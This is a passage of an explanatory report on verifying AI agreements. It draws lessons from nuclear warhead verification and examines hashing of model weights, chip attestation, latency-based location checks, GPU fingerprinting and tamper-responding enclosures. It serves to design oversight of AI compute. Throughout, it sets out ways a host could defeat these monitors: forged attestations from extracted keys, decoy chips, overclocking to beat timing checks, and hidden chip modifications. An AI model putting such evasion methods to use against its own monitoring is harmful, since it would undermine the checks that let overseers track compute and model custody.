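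Almost four years passed between the cutting of the seals at Yongbyon and North Korea's first nuclear test. Other governments had that time to act, though they failed to prevent the test. They would have almost no time to stop someone from copying model weights, since a two-terabyte checkpoint can pass through a 100-gigabit link in under three minutes. With an immediate alarm, a rival would still know when to stop relying on a custody claim. If it learned of the broken seal ten weeks late, it might have relied on a false claim for those ten weeks. An early warning is more useful for chips, because a host that breaks the seals on a cluster may still need weeks or months to train a large model on it.

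The recordings held in Iran show the risk of leaving evidence with the host, as some designs for monitoring AI clusters would. The agency's equipment recorded for more than 15 months under the stopgap, but Iran controlled whether anyone would see the results. If an AI host sent the verifier a hash of each day's log, the verifier could detect any later changes when it checked the log, but the host could still refuse to hand the log over. An agreement could treat refusal as a violation, though the rival would still not know what had happened. Sending the full log abroad every day would solve that problem but reveal more about the host's work than many hosts would accept.

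Inspectors who return to Iran can narrow the gap in the centrifuge count by establishing a new baseline, examining purchases of materials such as carbon fiber, and looking for the buildings and power supplies that hidden machines would need. A gap in the custody of model weights may be permanent, because someone could copy them over a fast link in minutes, so a three-minute lapse in monitoring can leave as much doubt as a three-year one. That doubt may matter less as newer models overtake the one that someone might have copied. But if rivals agree to slow AI development, old copies will stay valuable for longer.

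## Nuclear warheads that inspectors may not look inside

Inspectors can weigh and sample uranium powder before they seal its container. A nuclear warhead's owner will not let them do the same, because the warhead's shape and exact composition could help another country build a better bomb or find weaknesses in the warhead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also bars its nuclear-armed members from helping other members acquire nuclear weapons, so they may not share a design even with a friendly inspector.

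Arms control treaties have mostly avoided the problem by focusing on missiles and bombers. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the treaty left out short-range weapons and warheads in storage, and that no state has yet tried, under an arms control agreement, to confirm that another has dismantled warheads.

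A host could fool an inspector who sees only a closed container with a hoax, and so get credit for giving up a warhead it still has. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) describes two kinds of hoax. The host could keep the shape but replace the weapons-grade plutonium with a less valuable grade, or it could supply the right plutonium as rough slabs that would not work as a bomb.

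A host with a secret AI model has a similar problem. Comparing hashes keeps the weights secret, but both sides have to trust the device that reads the weights to compute the hash.

### Dismantling a bomb made of cobalt

In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began practicing the inspection of a warhead's dismantlement. According to Norway and the United Kingdom (2010), it was the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had tried to work together on this. They invented a treaty under which a fictional country, Torland, would dismantle its last ten Odin bombs. Luvania, a fictional country without nuclear weapons, would verify the dismantlement of one. The teams swapped their real roles, so the Norwegians played Torland and the British played the inspectors. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt, so there was no real weapon design to leak.

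The inspectors visited a mock weapons laboratory in Norway in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 to follow the bomb through it. They wanted to establish a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where the bomb's core was.

The inspectors began by sweeping the dismantlement area with gamma and neutron detectors, in case someone had hidden radioactive material there, and put seals on the inside of the building. After that they monitored every person, tool and container going in or out, except the sealed containers that Torland said held the bomb or its parts. Torland's staff took the bomb apart over several days. At agreed points they presented the core in a new sealed container, and the inspectors confirmed that it gave off the expected radiation. The inspectors then checked all the other containers, let them leave only if they held nothing radioactive, and finally swept the area again.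 If the area was clean at the start and at the end, and every other container that left was clean too, the core had to be in the container that Torland said it was in.

Torland protected its secrets by controlling the inspectors. They handed over their phones and watches, walked through a metal detector and took notes on numbered pads that Torland read afterwards. Torland supplied all the equipment used inside, and its own staff did the measuring and sealing while the inspectors watched. To stop Torland from swapping a seal for a duplicate, the inspectors put a dab of glitter-filled adhesive on each one and photographed the random pattern. They later compared the photographs on their own computer, outside the secure area.

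### A green light or a red one

The teams checked the core with an information barrier, a system that takes a secret measurement and releases only a yes or a no. They designed it together, and each country built one. A germanium detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays coming from the container, which differ from one radioactive material to another. An electronic unit compared these energies with those the declared material should emit. It then showed a green light if enough of the material was present or a red light if not, and deleted the data.

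The inspectors used the barrier four times and got a green light each time. They reported high confidence that the declared objects had moved through the declared process, and Torland was satisfied that its secrets were safe.

The green light confirmed only that a certain material was present. Torland had not declared how much there should be, so the barrier could not check for a minimum mass. Norway and the United Kingdom later developed the system to measure real plutonium and check whether the ratio of two of its isotopes (forms of an element whose atoms differ in weight), plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, exceeded an agreed threshold. They tested this at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. The exact ratio in a warhead may be secret, but a host might agree to disclose that it is above a certain level. The two governments' *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still described the barrier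 as a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection.

### What the teams could not settle

Some of the problems in 2009 were mundane. Seals peeled off painted walls, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal. Torland had draped covers over sensitive tools, and the covers could have hidden a shielded box for smuggling material out. Torland also had too few staff, and at times inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.

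Two problems were more basic. Nobody checked whether the equipment Torland supplied worked as claimed, because the teams only pretended to do that part. And none of the measurements could show that the object was an Odin bomb in the first place, which the teams called the initialization problem. Torland provided some documents with serial numbers and dates, but Norway and the United Kingdom judged that such documents have limited value without supporting evidence.

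A third exercise, in December 2010, went worse. British hosts received Norwegian inspectors at a real British weapons establishment. The organizers told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. The hosts withheld the building plans and described the building ambiguously. They also refused to discuss how the containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether a seal on one would work. The inspectors left without working out how someone might divert material. A US–British exercise in 2010 and 2011 also showed that confidence between the two sides could be easily disrupted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

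The initialization problem also applies to model weights. A matching hash doesn't show that the declared weights are those of the host's most capable model, or that the model does what the host says. To check either claim, the verifier needs evidence about the model from before the host committed to the hash, or a way to test the model.

### Whose equipment to use

A measuring device brought by the inspectors could contain a hidden transmitter or memory that carries secrets out of the building, while one supplied by the host could be rigged to give a passing result for anything. The host therefore checks that the device won't leak secrets, and the inspectors check that its results are genuine. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, call the host's check certification and the inspectors' check authentication.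 Either is fairly easy alone, but doing both is harder because whoever has the device last could alter it, so each side wants to be the last to examine it in private.

MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposed a procedure for satisfying both sides:

1. The two sides design the device together, with no component that either of them doesn't fully understand.
2. The host examines several identical copies and certifies them.
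3. The inspectors pick one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home.
4. They examine the copy they took home in any way they like.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy together, then use it.

The host is the last to examine the copies of the measuring device in private, but it doesn't know which copy the inspectors will use and which they will take apart. If it rigs them all, the inspectors may find out when they take one apart. If it rigs only one, the inspectors will probably use a different one. The inspectors never need to open the copy that measured the warhead, and the host would not let them, because that copy might have retained secret information.

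The procedure depends on someone watching the copies after the selection, in a building the host owns. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledged that this could become cumbersome and expensive, and that nobody understood well how random selection would work in practice. They also assumed that both sides were committed to the agreement, partly because each would take a turn as inspector. Rivals in AI might not be able to assume the same commitment.

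Joint testing is difficult too. The natural test is to give the device a known sample without telling the host which one it is. But the samples would be kilograms of weapons material inside the host's facility, and MacArthur and colleagues could hardly imagine how to keep the host from knowing. A device that hashes weights would be easier to test, since the verifier could feed it files whose hashes it already knew. But someone could still have built the device to pass every test and give a false answer only when a particular pattern appears in the data.

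Kowitt and colleagues describe a version in which the inspectors supply *n* copies of the equipment, the host takes apart all but two, and the inspection uses the remaining two interchangeably. If the inspectors have altered two copies, the chance that those two are the ones left is 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)]. With ten copies that is 1 in 45, and with a hundred it is 1 in 4,950.

The host's odds are worse if the inspectors alter only one copy, which survives with probability 2/*n*, or one time in five with ten copies. The inspectors would have trouble faking a measurement with a single altered copy, because the unaltered one would give a different result. But the altered copy could still leak a secret, which is what the host fears here.

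### Keeping secrets away from the electronics

Random selection works only if inspectors can find what is wrong with a copy by taking it apart, so designers have tried to make the electronics simple enough to check. The British and Norwegian barrier used standard commercial components in modules that the host could swap at the inspectors' request, which let the inspectors examine the ones removed. Its designers also wrote the software twice, in a high-level language and in low-level assembly code, to find out which was easier to verify. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, by Rachel Helguero, Steven Hammon and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, examines supplying a barrier's hardware and its built-in software separately. Other researchers have suggested using computers from the 1980s, whose chips have much larger features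 than modern ones.

Another approach is to scramble the secret before it reaches any electronics. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to do this, and Vavrek and colleagues tested its central measurement at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The method passes a beam of high-energy photons through the warhead. Each isotope absorbs photons at characteristic energies, so the beam comes out weaker at those energies. The beam then hits a foil containing some of the same isotopes, in amounts that the host chose and keeps secret. The foil absorbs some of the remaining photons and gives off others at the same energies. Detectors record the photons from the foil, while thick lead shields the detectors from radiation coming directly from the warhead.

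In simplified terms, the brightness the inspectors record at one energy is *W* × *F*, where *W* is the share of photons that gets through the warhead and *F* depends on the foil. They know the product but neither factor. A reading of 12 could mean that the warhead let through 60% and the foil's factor was 20, or 30% and 40. If they measure a second warhead with the same foil, *F* is the same for both, so matching readings suggest matching warheads. They repeat the comparison from several random angles to catch a fake warhead that has the right materials in the wrong shape.

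Vavrek and colleagues had no warheads, so they used plates of depleted uranium between slabs of plastic. For the hoax, they replaced the uranium with lead sheets that matched its mass per unit area to within 1%. The measurements distinguished the two with high confidence.

This method gives the host less reason to fear the inspectors' detectors, because the detectors receive only scrambled information. Some risk remains because the inspectors see the scrambled readings rather than only a yes or no. A method developed at Princeton reveals less. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues used fast neutrons and non-electronic detectors to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. According to Vavrek and colleagues, the original version could not tell weapon materials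 from some well-chosen substitutes.

All these comparisons need one warhead that everyone accepts as real, which is the initialization problem again. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that inspectors arrive unannounced at a launch site and pick a warhead at random from a missile on active duty, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. An AI verifier might be able to do something similar by picking a server at random from those already doing the host's most important work and hashing the model running there. This would be weaker evidence, because a host can replace the model on a server in minutes.

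Danagoulian's group has since combined scrambling with very simple electronics. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed that the scrambling also works with neutrons. Kowitt and colleagues then built a barrier for such measurements from about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each about a centimeter across. It has no software, and inspectors can X-ray or dismantle any part. Only 15 of the parts handle the raw signal.

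Faster neutrons reach the detector sooner, so their arrival time reveals their energy. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive during agreed intervals of a few microseconds and displays the total on a row of lights. One interval covers an energy at which uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons, and another covers energies at which it doesn't. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a hoax object made of depleted uranium, a gap about six times the combined measurement error. The team had not yet tested the device on objects with the wrong shape. It also had not worked out how to authenticate the detector, power supply and cables, or how to stop someone from swapping a part during shipping.

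### Whether anyone can prove a chip honest

Researchers have looked for methods without electronics because it is hard to prove electronics safe. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya quotes Kemp and colleagues' conclusion that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system." Cankaya adds that nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but have failed with anything beyond extremely minimal chips.

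Inspectors can find many flaws in a device, but they cannot show that none remain. That conclusion concerned devices far simpler than an AI chip, which has billions of transistors. Kowitt and colleagues note that X-ray imaging cannot resolve features of around 50 nanometers, and the features on AI chips are smaller still. Cankaya cites researchers who altered a chip's behavior by changing the trace chemicals that make its silicon conduct, without adding circuitry or changing the layout. Such a change is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

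Functional tests, which check what a chip does, give negligible assurance against a sophisticated modification that leaves normal behavior intact, according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026). X-ray scans and dismantling reveal more but are too slow and expensive to use on every chip. Mathematical proof can help with part of the problem. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers lead significant advance in processor verification for CHERIoT-Ibex* describes proofs that a processor's design behaves as intended under all possible conditions, but a factory could still produce a chip that differs from the design.

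Random selection is also harder when there are many chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors confirm that a few randomly selected chips match the agreed design. If someone has altered the whole batch, one chip is enough to reveal it, provided the inspectors can recognize the alteration. But if the host has altered only 100 of a cluster's 100,000 chips, destroying 100 chips at random would give the inspectors less than a 10% chance of picking an altered one. They would have to destroy about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

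Designers also can't use cruder parts, as they could for a warhead, because nobody can run a large AI model on 500 resistors and transistors. A separate device that only hashes the weights could be much simpler than an AI chip, but it still needs many thousands of logic gates and has to be fast. If a 1980s computer could hash 10 kilobytes a second, it would need more than six years to process a two-terabyte checkpoint.

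Model weights have one advantage over warheads. Two computers that haven't been tampered with will always compute the same hash of the same file, whereas two measurements of the same warhead always differ slightly. Each side can therefore compute the hash on a machine it trusts and compare results, provided the host can keep the verifier's machine from leaking the weights. Cankaya recommends building on such cross-checks and strongly advises against trying to develop AI chips that two rivals would both trust.

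*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees more promise in improving trust in the chips themselves. It surveys ways to attack a chip from design through manufacture, along with the known countermeasures, and concludes that no single technique provides enough protection. It proposes layering several techniques and applying the strictest checks to the chips whose corruption would do the most damage. Neutral authorities could carry out the checks, and manufacturers could share data in ways that protect their trade secrets.

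The approach suits a cluster in which a few chips monitor the thousands that do the computing, because inspectors could focus mostly on the few. It would make tampering harder and more likely to be caught, which may be enough to deter a company or a small state. A rival that fears a major power's intelligence service would still have to accept some chance that a compromised chip had passed every check. It would also have to trust the neutral authority, which might be difficult because so few places can make advanced chips.

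## Signed attestation from AI chips

Many AI chips now in data centers have built-in support for remote attestation, in which a chip signs a report stating which hardware and software are running, and someone elsewhere checks the signature. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, offers this as part of a package called confidential computing. The package's users are mainly companies with trade secrets. For example, an AI company may want to run its model on a customer's machines without letting the customer copy the weights.

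The package also uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's other software cannot read. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the processor encrypts this area's memory with keys that the machine's operating system never holds. The protection extends to the AI chip and its links to the main processor, so the weights are protected even while the model is running.

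### How one attestation works

NVIDIA has published only an outline of the process. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest by intercepting messages between an NVIDIA H100 and the software that controls it. An attestation goes roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, the factory burns a secret key into the chip. Each chip has a different key, and nobody can change it afterwards. NVIDIA issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA chip.
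2. When the chip starts up, it checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of its built-in software before running it. It also measures the software, which means computing a hash of it, and mixes some of these hashes with the secret key to make a second key for signing reports.
3. The software doing the checking follows a chain of five certificates from the second key back to NVIDIA's root certificate. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them have been revoked.
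4. The chip sends a signed report containing up to 64 hashes of its built-in software and settings.
5. The checking software compares these hashes with reference values from NVIDIA. If any of them differ, the chip fails.

If the chip passes, a key server can release the decryption key for the weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this step in the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard from the company OPAQUE. The protected program first asks the key server for a single-use random number. The signed evidence has to include this number, so a host can't change the software and then resend an earlier passing report. The server then encrypts the decryption key so that only the program that passed can open it. OPAQUE said it had run the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers, though its public demonstration uses synthetic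 evidence instead of real chips.

The AI chip's report covers only part of the machine, and Intel warns that attesting the AI chip alone is not a complete solution. The program that loads the model starts on the main processor, which for the H100 has to be an Intel or AMD CPU with its own trusted execution environment. The main processor therefore signs a second report with a hash of the software it loaded at launch. That software could link the reports to a particular model by hashing the weights as it loads them and refusing any that don't match the host's commitment.

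### Which chips support it

NVIDIA supports confidential computing on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips, which are its three latest generations for data centers. On Hopper, a machine can use eight chips together in a protected mode, but the traffic between them is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts that traffic. Both rely on an Intel or AMD main processor. With Rubin, the protected area can cover a whole rack of 72 AI chips and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera main processors. A claim about a large training cluster would still have to combine attestations from hundreds of racks.

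The protection has little effect on speed. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that turning it on reduced a large Qwen model's output by 1% to 7.5% in tests on Blackwell chips. On October 21, 2026, the company introduced a version for AI developers that rent whole servers in other companies' data centers, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

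Apple is one large user of signed attestation. Its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company began running some of its AI features on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centers. Apple wants to assure iPhone owners that neither Google nor Apple's own staff can read their requests. InfoQ (2026) reported that the rollout would continue as a preview through the summer and that the companies had not disclosed its capacity.

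Apple added several safeguards to the standard package. It keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, to which entries can be added but not removed. For components that someone could use to steal user data, it requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors. It also says it does "not rely solely on confidential computing technologies" to stop attacks by people with privileged access. Two rival governments would have more reason to want extra safeguards than Apple, which has a contract with Google and can stop sending it data at any time.

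### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that its signer had a key certified by NVIDIA and that the report's hashes match approved software. If the key has never left its chip, the report also proves that a genuine chip started up with that software and answered the latest challenge.

Attestation typically happens once, at startup, and the result is current only briefly, so a verifier that wants up-to-date information has to request new attestations repeatedly. The hardware prevents changes to the chip's built-in software until the next reset, which reduces the risk between checks.

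Someone also has to know what the code does. If both sides approved a program without noticing that it wrote the weights to an ordinary disk, the attestation reports would be valid even as the weights leaked. Apple deals with this by publishing its software so that outside researchers can examine it. An AI company would probably not want to publish the software that runs its best model. The rival's experts might be able to inspect the code in a secure room instead, and leave with only its hash.

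An attestation report doesn't show whether anyone copied the weights before the host encrypted them. Suppose a company finishes training a model and saves an unencrypted checkpoint to a drive in a safe, then encrypts the weights and moves them to attested chips. Every report from those chips would be accurate, but a rival couldn't learn about the drive from them. A report also can't rule out a second cluster with the same weights, because the host could leave attestation off there.

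This weakness follows from why companies buy the technology. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said that the Weight Custody Manifest "protects the model from the customer." The owner of the weights asks for proof because it doesn't trust the operator of the machines. Under an agreement between states, however, the same host may own both the weights and the machines and hold the decryption key.

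In principle, a host could train the model inside protected hardware from the start and have the hardware generate the encryption key, so that no person ever held it. The custody record would then begin before the weights existed, as a uniqueness claim requires. However, the host could never read its own weights, which its researchers need to do to fix and study the model. Every rack used for training would also have to stay protected throughout the run.

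### Whom the rival has to trust

An inspector's seal depends on the agency that made it. With attestation, the rival has to trust a longer list of parties, some of which may be in the host's own country:

- The chip designer could build in a hidden way to sign false reports or read the protected memory. Gu and colleagues found most of the relevant software closed to outsiders. With the protection switched on, 1,042 of the H100's control-register addresses still returned information to the machine's operator, and nobody outside NVIDIA could say what all of them were for.
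- The factory could alter the chip or keep a copy of the key it burns in.
- Whoever holds the keys that sign certificates could certify a fake chip. NVIDIA describes three levels of such keys for its network switches: a root key, one at headquarters and one for each manufacturing facility. The H100's certificates also pass through several levels. A spy who stole a facility's key might not need to tamper with any chip.
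- The companies that make the main processor and publish the reference values could approve software that leaks.
- Whoever has physical access to the machine could try to get the keys out. Between states, this is usually the host.

If the United States were the host, a Chinese verifier would rely on an American designer that the US government could pressure in secret. Using Chinese chips would reverse the problem. Apple's requirement for two vendors suggests the partial solution of demanding signatures from two devices, one made by each side. A false report would then require both to fail. But the host would have physical access to both, and inspectors still have no accepted way to prove that a chip can be trusted.

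### Physical attacks that vendors exclude

NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) sets out the limits of the protection. The design is meant to resist software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as inserting a device into the connection between the processor and the AI chip to record the traffic. The paper lists "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service as out of scope.

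Gu and colleagues' example of a more sophisticated attack is opening the chip's package to probe the inside, which they note is difficult and would probably destroy the chip. That would deter a thief who has rented eight chips from a cloud company, but a government with 100,000 chips could ruin a thousand while learning how to do it and still have 99% of its cluster.

Researchers with physical access to machines have already forged attestations. If an attacker extracts a real key, signatures forged with it are valid and, as Pogorelec points out, don't reveal the theft. The vendor can revoke the key, but only after someone discovers the theft. A metal seal is better in this respect, because anyone who opens it without permission must at least hide the damage.

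The harm one stolen key can do depends on what the host has claimed. If the host has claimed that its weights can run only on certain chips, one key may be enough to get around that restriction, because an impostor could use it to pass the check, obtain the decryption key and make an unprotected copy of the whole model. But to hide the removal of a thousand chips, a host might need the keys from all of them.

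Excluding denial of service suits commercial customers, who mostly want to keep their data secret and can live with an outage, since switching off a machine leaks nothing. But a rival would lose its evidence if the reports stopped, and the host could blame a power cut or a software update. An agreement would have to say how long a chip may go without reporting before inspectors can examine it.

### Checking location by response time

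Attestation can also be used to check the first claim on a host's list, that its chips are where it declared them. A verifier's server sends a challenge to a chip and times the signed reply. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the round trip was at most about 400 kilometers and the chip is at most about 200 kilometers away. This places the chip within a circle around the server. When several servers in different places repeat the test, the chip must be where their circles overlap.

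A host can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away than it is, but it cannot speed up the signal in a fiber to make the chip look closer. Radio signals are faster, traveling at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a careful verifier would allow for radio links and use 300 kilometers as the limit in this example. The verifier can own the servers and read its own clocks, so it doesn't need the host's records.

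Locating a chip within a circle 200 kilometers across shows that it hasn't gone to another continent, but not that it is still in the declared building. Putting a server at the data center's gate would help, but small uncertainties about the chip's processing time would then matter. In fiber, every 10 microseconds of unexplained delay adds a kilometer to the possible distance.

Governments are already interested in using such checks to enforce export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends considering them because they use attestation features the chips already have, at relatively low cost. The checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. On-site inspections are effective but labor-intensive, and a host could stage a video tour or fake one with AI. Avellar suggests combining the methods, so that an unusual response time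 could prompt a video check or a visit.

Location checks are useful to an export authority even if they catch only some smugglers. A rival state would worry most about a secret cluster, which the checks would miss because undeclared chips are never sent a challenge. The checks can still help a verifier track a known stock of chips, which limits what a host could move to a secret site.

If the host extracts a chip's key, a decoy at the declared site can sign the replies while the real chip works somewhere else.

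### Identifying chips by their physical differences

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to identify chips without a stored key. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same model. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the parts reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and the program records that order as a fingerprint.

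A host could record one fingerprint and keep sending it, so the program takes a seed, a starting number that changes the race. Before the chips go on sale, the verifier or the manufacturer would collect fingerprints for many seeds. Later, the verifier would have the program run on the chip with an unused seed and compare the result with the fingerprint collected for that seed.

The two researchers tested this on 24 NVIDIA H200 chips rented through a cloud service. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and got every chip right when they took the better match from two runs.

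This is a good result for a first test, but 24 chips is a tiny fraction of a cluster. If 1.2% of single checks failed in a cluster of 100,000 chips, each round would misidentify 1,200 of them. The perfect score with two runs is still statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%. Larger clusters should also contain more chips with similar fingerprints, although collecting more fingerprints per chip would help. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same after a chip has aged, traveled or run at a different temperature.

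Timing may be a bigger problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, while a location check has to measure milliseconds. If a host found a way to run the program 1% faster than the verifier expected, it would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of about 2,900 kilometers by fiber. Tee and Happel recognize this risk and note that a host might overclock the chip, or run it above its normal speed. The method would also fail if a host could simulate a chip well enough to produce its fingerprint without having the chip there. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that a host couldn't be sure it had beaten them all.

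Fingerprinting reduces the number of parties a rival has to trust. If the rival's own inspectors collect the fingerprints on their first visit, the method does not depend on anyone having kept a factory key secret. But a fingerprint identifies only the chip, not the software running on it, so fingerprinting could not replace attestation for claims about models.

### Useful between companies, but not enough between rivals

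The best argument for attestation is that recent NVIDIA chips already support it. A host with these chips may only have to change its settings and accept a slowdown of a few percent, while most of the alternatives for AI clusters would require new equipment. Attestation also reveals little to the verifier, who sees the chip's identity and the hashes of its software, but not the weights or what users ask the model.

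Companies benefit from signed attestation. NVIDIA has published a design in which an AI developer delivers encrypted weights to a customer's site, and a key server releases the key only after attestation. The customer never sees the weights, nor the developer the customer's data. Each would risk its business if caught cheating, and neither is likely to have a laboratory for taking chips apart. Security experts want more confidential computing of this kind. Leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked it fourth in importance among the priorities in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026).

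Signed attestation was designed mostly to protect AI systems from thieves and saboteurs. Johnston and Maerli's warning about using domestic security equipment to check on a state applies here too, because NVIDIA's white paper excludes the attacks that a state owning the chips would be best placed to carry out.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about the long run in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND. They think features built into chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, because no other method can monitor a chip's work so closely. But they say these features currently face "severe security challenges", including untrusted suppliers, and warn that insecure chips may need to be replaced. They want chip companies to adopt open designs for the security features so that both sides could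 examine them.

Baker and colleagues treat attestation as one of six layers of verification. Two of the others use separate devices outside the chips, and the remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. A host that had extracted its chips' keys would also have to defeat equipment built by someone else and keep its engineers quiet. Baker and colleagues expect that hosts could get around both the chip features and the outside devices until researchers have made substantial progress.

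A rival could reasonably start using attestation today to keep an inventory of declared chips and catch careless violations, but would be unwise to give up an important military advantage because of a signature alone. Most of the attacks that NVIDIA excludes would become much harder if inspectors could be sure that nobody had opened the machines, so the value of a signed report depends heavily on the chip's physical enclosure.

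## Tamper-resistant enclosures and secure weight modules

One way to protect the keys and data in AI chips is to put existing chips in an enclosure that reacts to intrusion. A more ambitious approach is to build a new device that stores a model's weights and runs the model but has no command for exporting the weights. Both approaches are still mostly at the design stage.

### Evidence, resistance and response

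*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) distinguishes between tamper-evident, tamper-resistant and tamper-responding hardware. Tamper-evident hardware, such as a metal seal, lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but doesn't stop it. Tamper-resistant hardware, such as a safe, makes an attack too expensive for some attackers but not all. Tamper-responding hardware acts when it detects an attack, usually by erasing its secrets. The devices in which banks keep their cryptographic keys are typically tamper-responding.

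The usual benchmark is FIPS 140, a US government standard with four levels for devices that hold cryptographic keys. At level 3, the device has to erase its keys when someone opens its cover. At level 4, it has to detect penetration of the casing from any direction and cope with abnormal voltages and temperatures, which attackers use to make chips misbehave. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, counted four level 4 devices on sale, all from IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although attackers had broken an older IBM model. The makers reveal little about their defenses, so outsiders cannot easily judge how a device would fare against a state attacker. Gekker and colleagues say that the current version of the standard was not written with such attackers explicitly in mind.

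Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for checking how a host has used its chips. A host would have to tamper with many chips to hide a large training run, and inspectors would probably notice.

Inspecting enclosures for tampering after the fact doesn't protect model weights, because the host needs to break into only one machine to copy them. Suppose 10,000 machines each hold the same model and the host breaks into one. Inspectors who examine 100 machines at random have a 1% chance of picking that machine, and by then the weights have already been copied. An enclosure that protects weights therefore has to erase them before an intruder can read them.

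### An enclosure for existing chips

Petrie and Aarne's report belongs to a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The design puts an AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small computer that monitors the chip and signs statements about what the chip has done. The enclosure could surround one chip, a tray of chips, a rack or, at the extreme, a whole data center.

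A fine conducting track winds back and forth through the enclosure's walls, with passes so close together that a drill would disturb it. A circuit continuously measures the track's resistance or capacitance, and any damage changes the reading. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and rapid temperature changes. Several sensors can trigger the response independently, so an attacker gains little by disabling one. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

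Another version can protect its secrets without a battery. No two enclosures have exactly the same electrical properties, so the device can measure its own walls at startup and calculate a secret key from the result. If someone has drilled through a wall, the measurements change and the device can't recover the key. The calculation may take seconds, though, and the device must respond to some attacks on a running chip within milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne would therefore combine this method with active sensors.

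When the sensors detect an intruder, the enclosure erases its data and keys, including the key that signs its statements. This keeps the secrets from a thief, but a host that no longer minds being caught could still use the chip again without monitoring. An agreement might therefore also require the enclosure to disable the chip permanently, either with a surge of voltage from a capacitor or by flipping thousands of one-way switches built into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) separates the tamper response from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise, a rival who found a flaw might be able to disable a country's AI chips by sending a message.

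Inspectors can check for tampering remotely. Each chip frequently sends an "all OK" signal, and inspectors investigate any chip that stops sending it. If the signal requires the signing key, a chip that has erased its key in response to tampering can't send it.

Inspectors can also examine the enclosure on site. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes options for nuclear inspectors, such as looking for scratches in anodized aluminum, whose surface layer differs visibly from the metal below, or running an electromagnetic instrument over a metal wall to find places where someone has drilled, plugged or rewelded it. But ordinary work also scratches enclosures, and inspectors may be unable to reach the back of a large cabinet. Electronic sensors can monitor the surfaces that inspectors can't reach, but they need power and a record that the host can't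 reset.

### Heat, cables, repairs and false alarms

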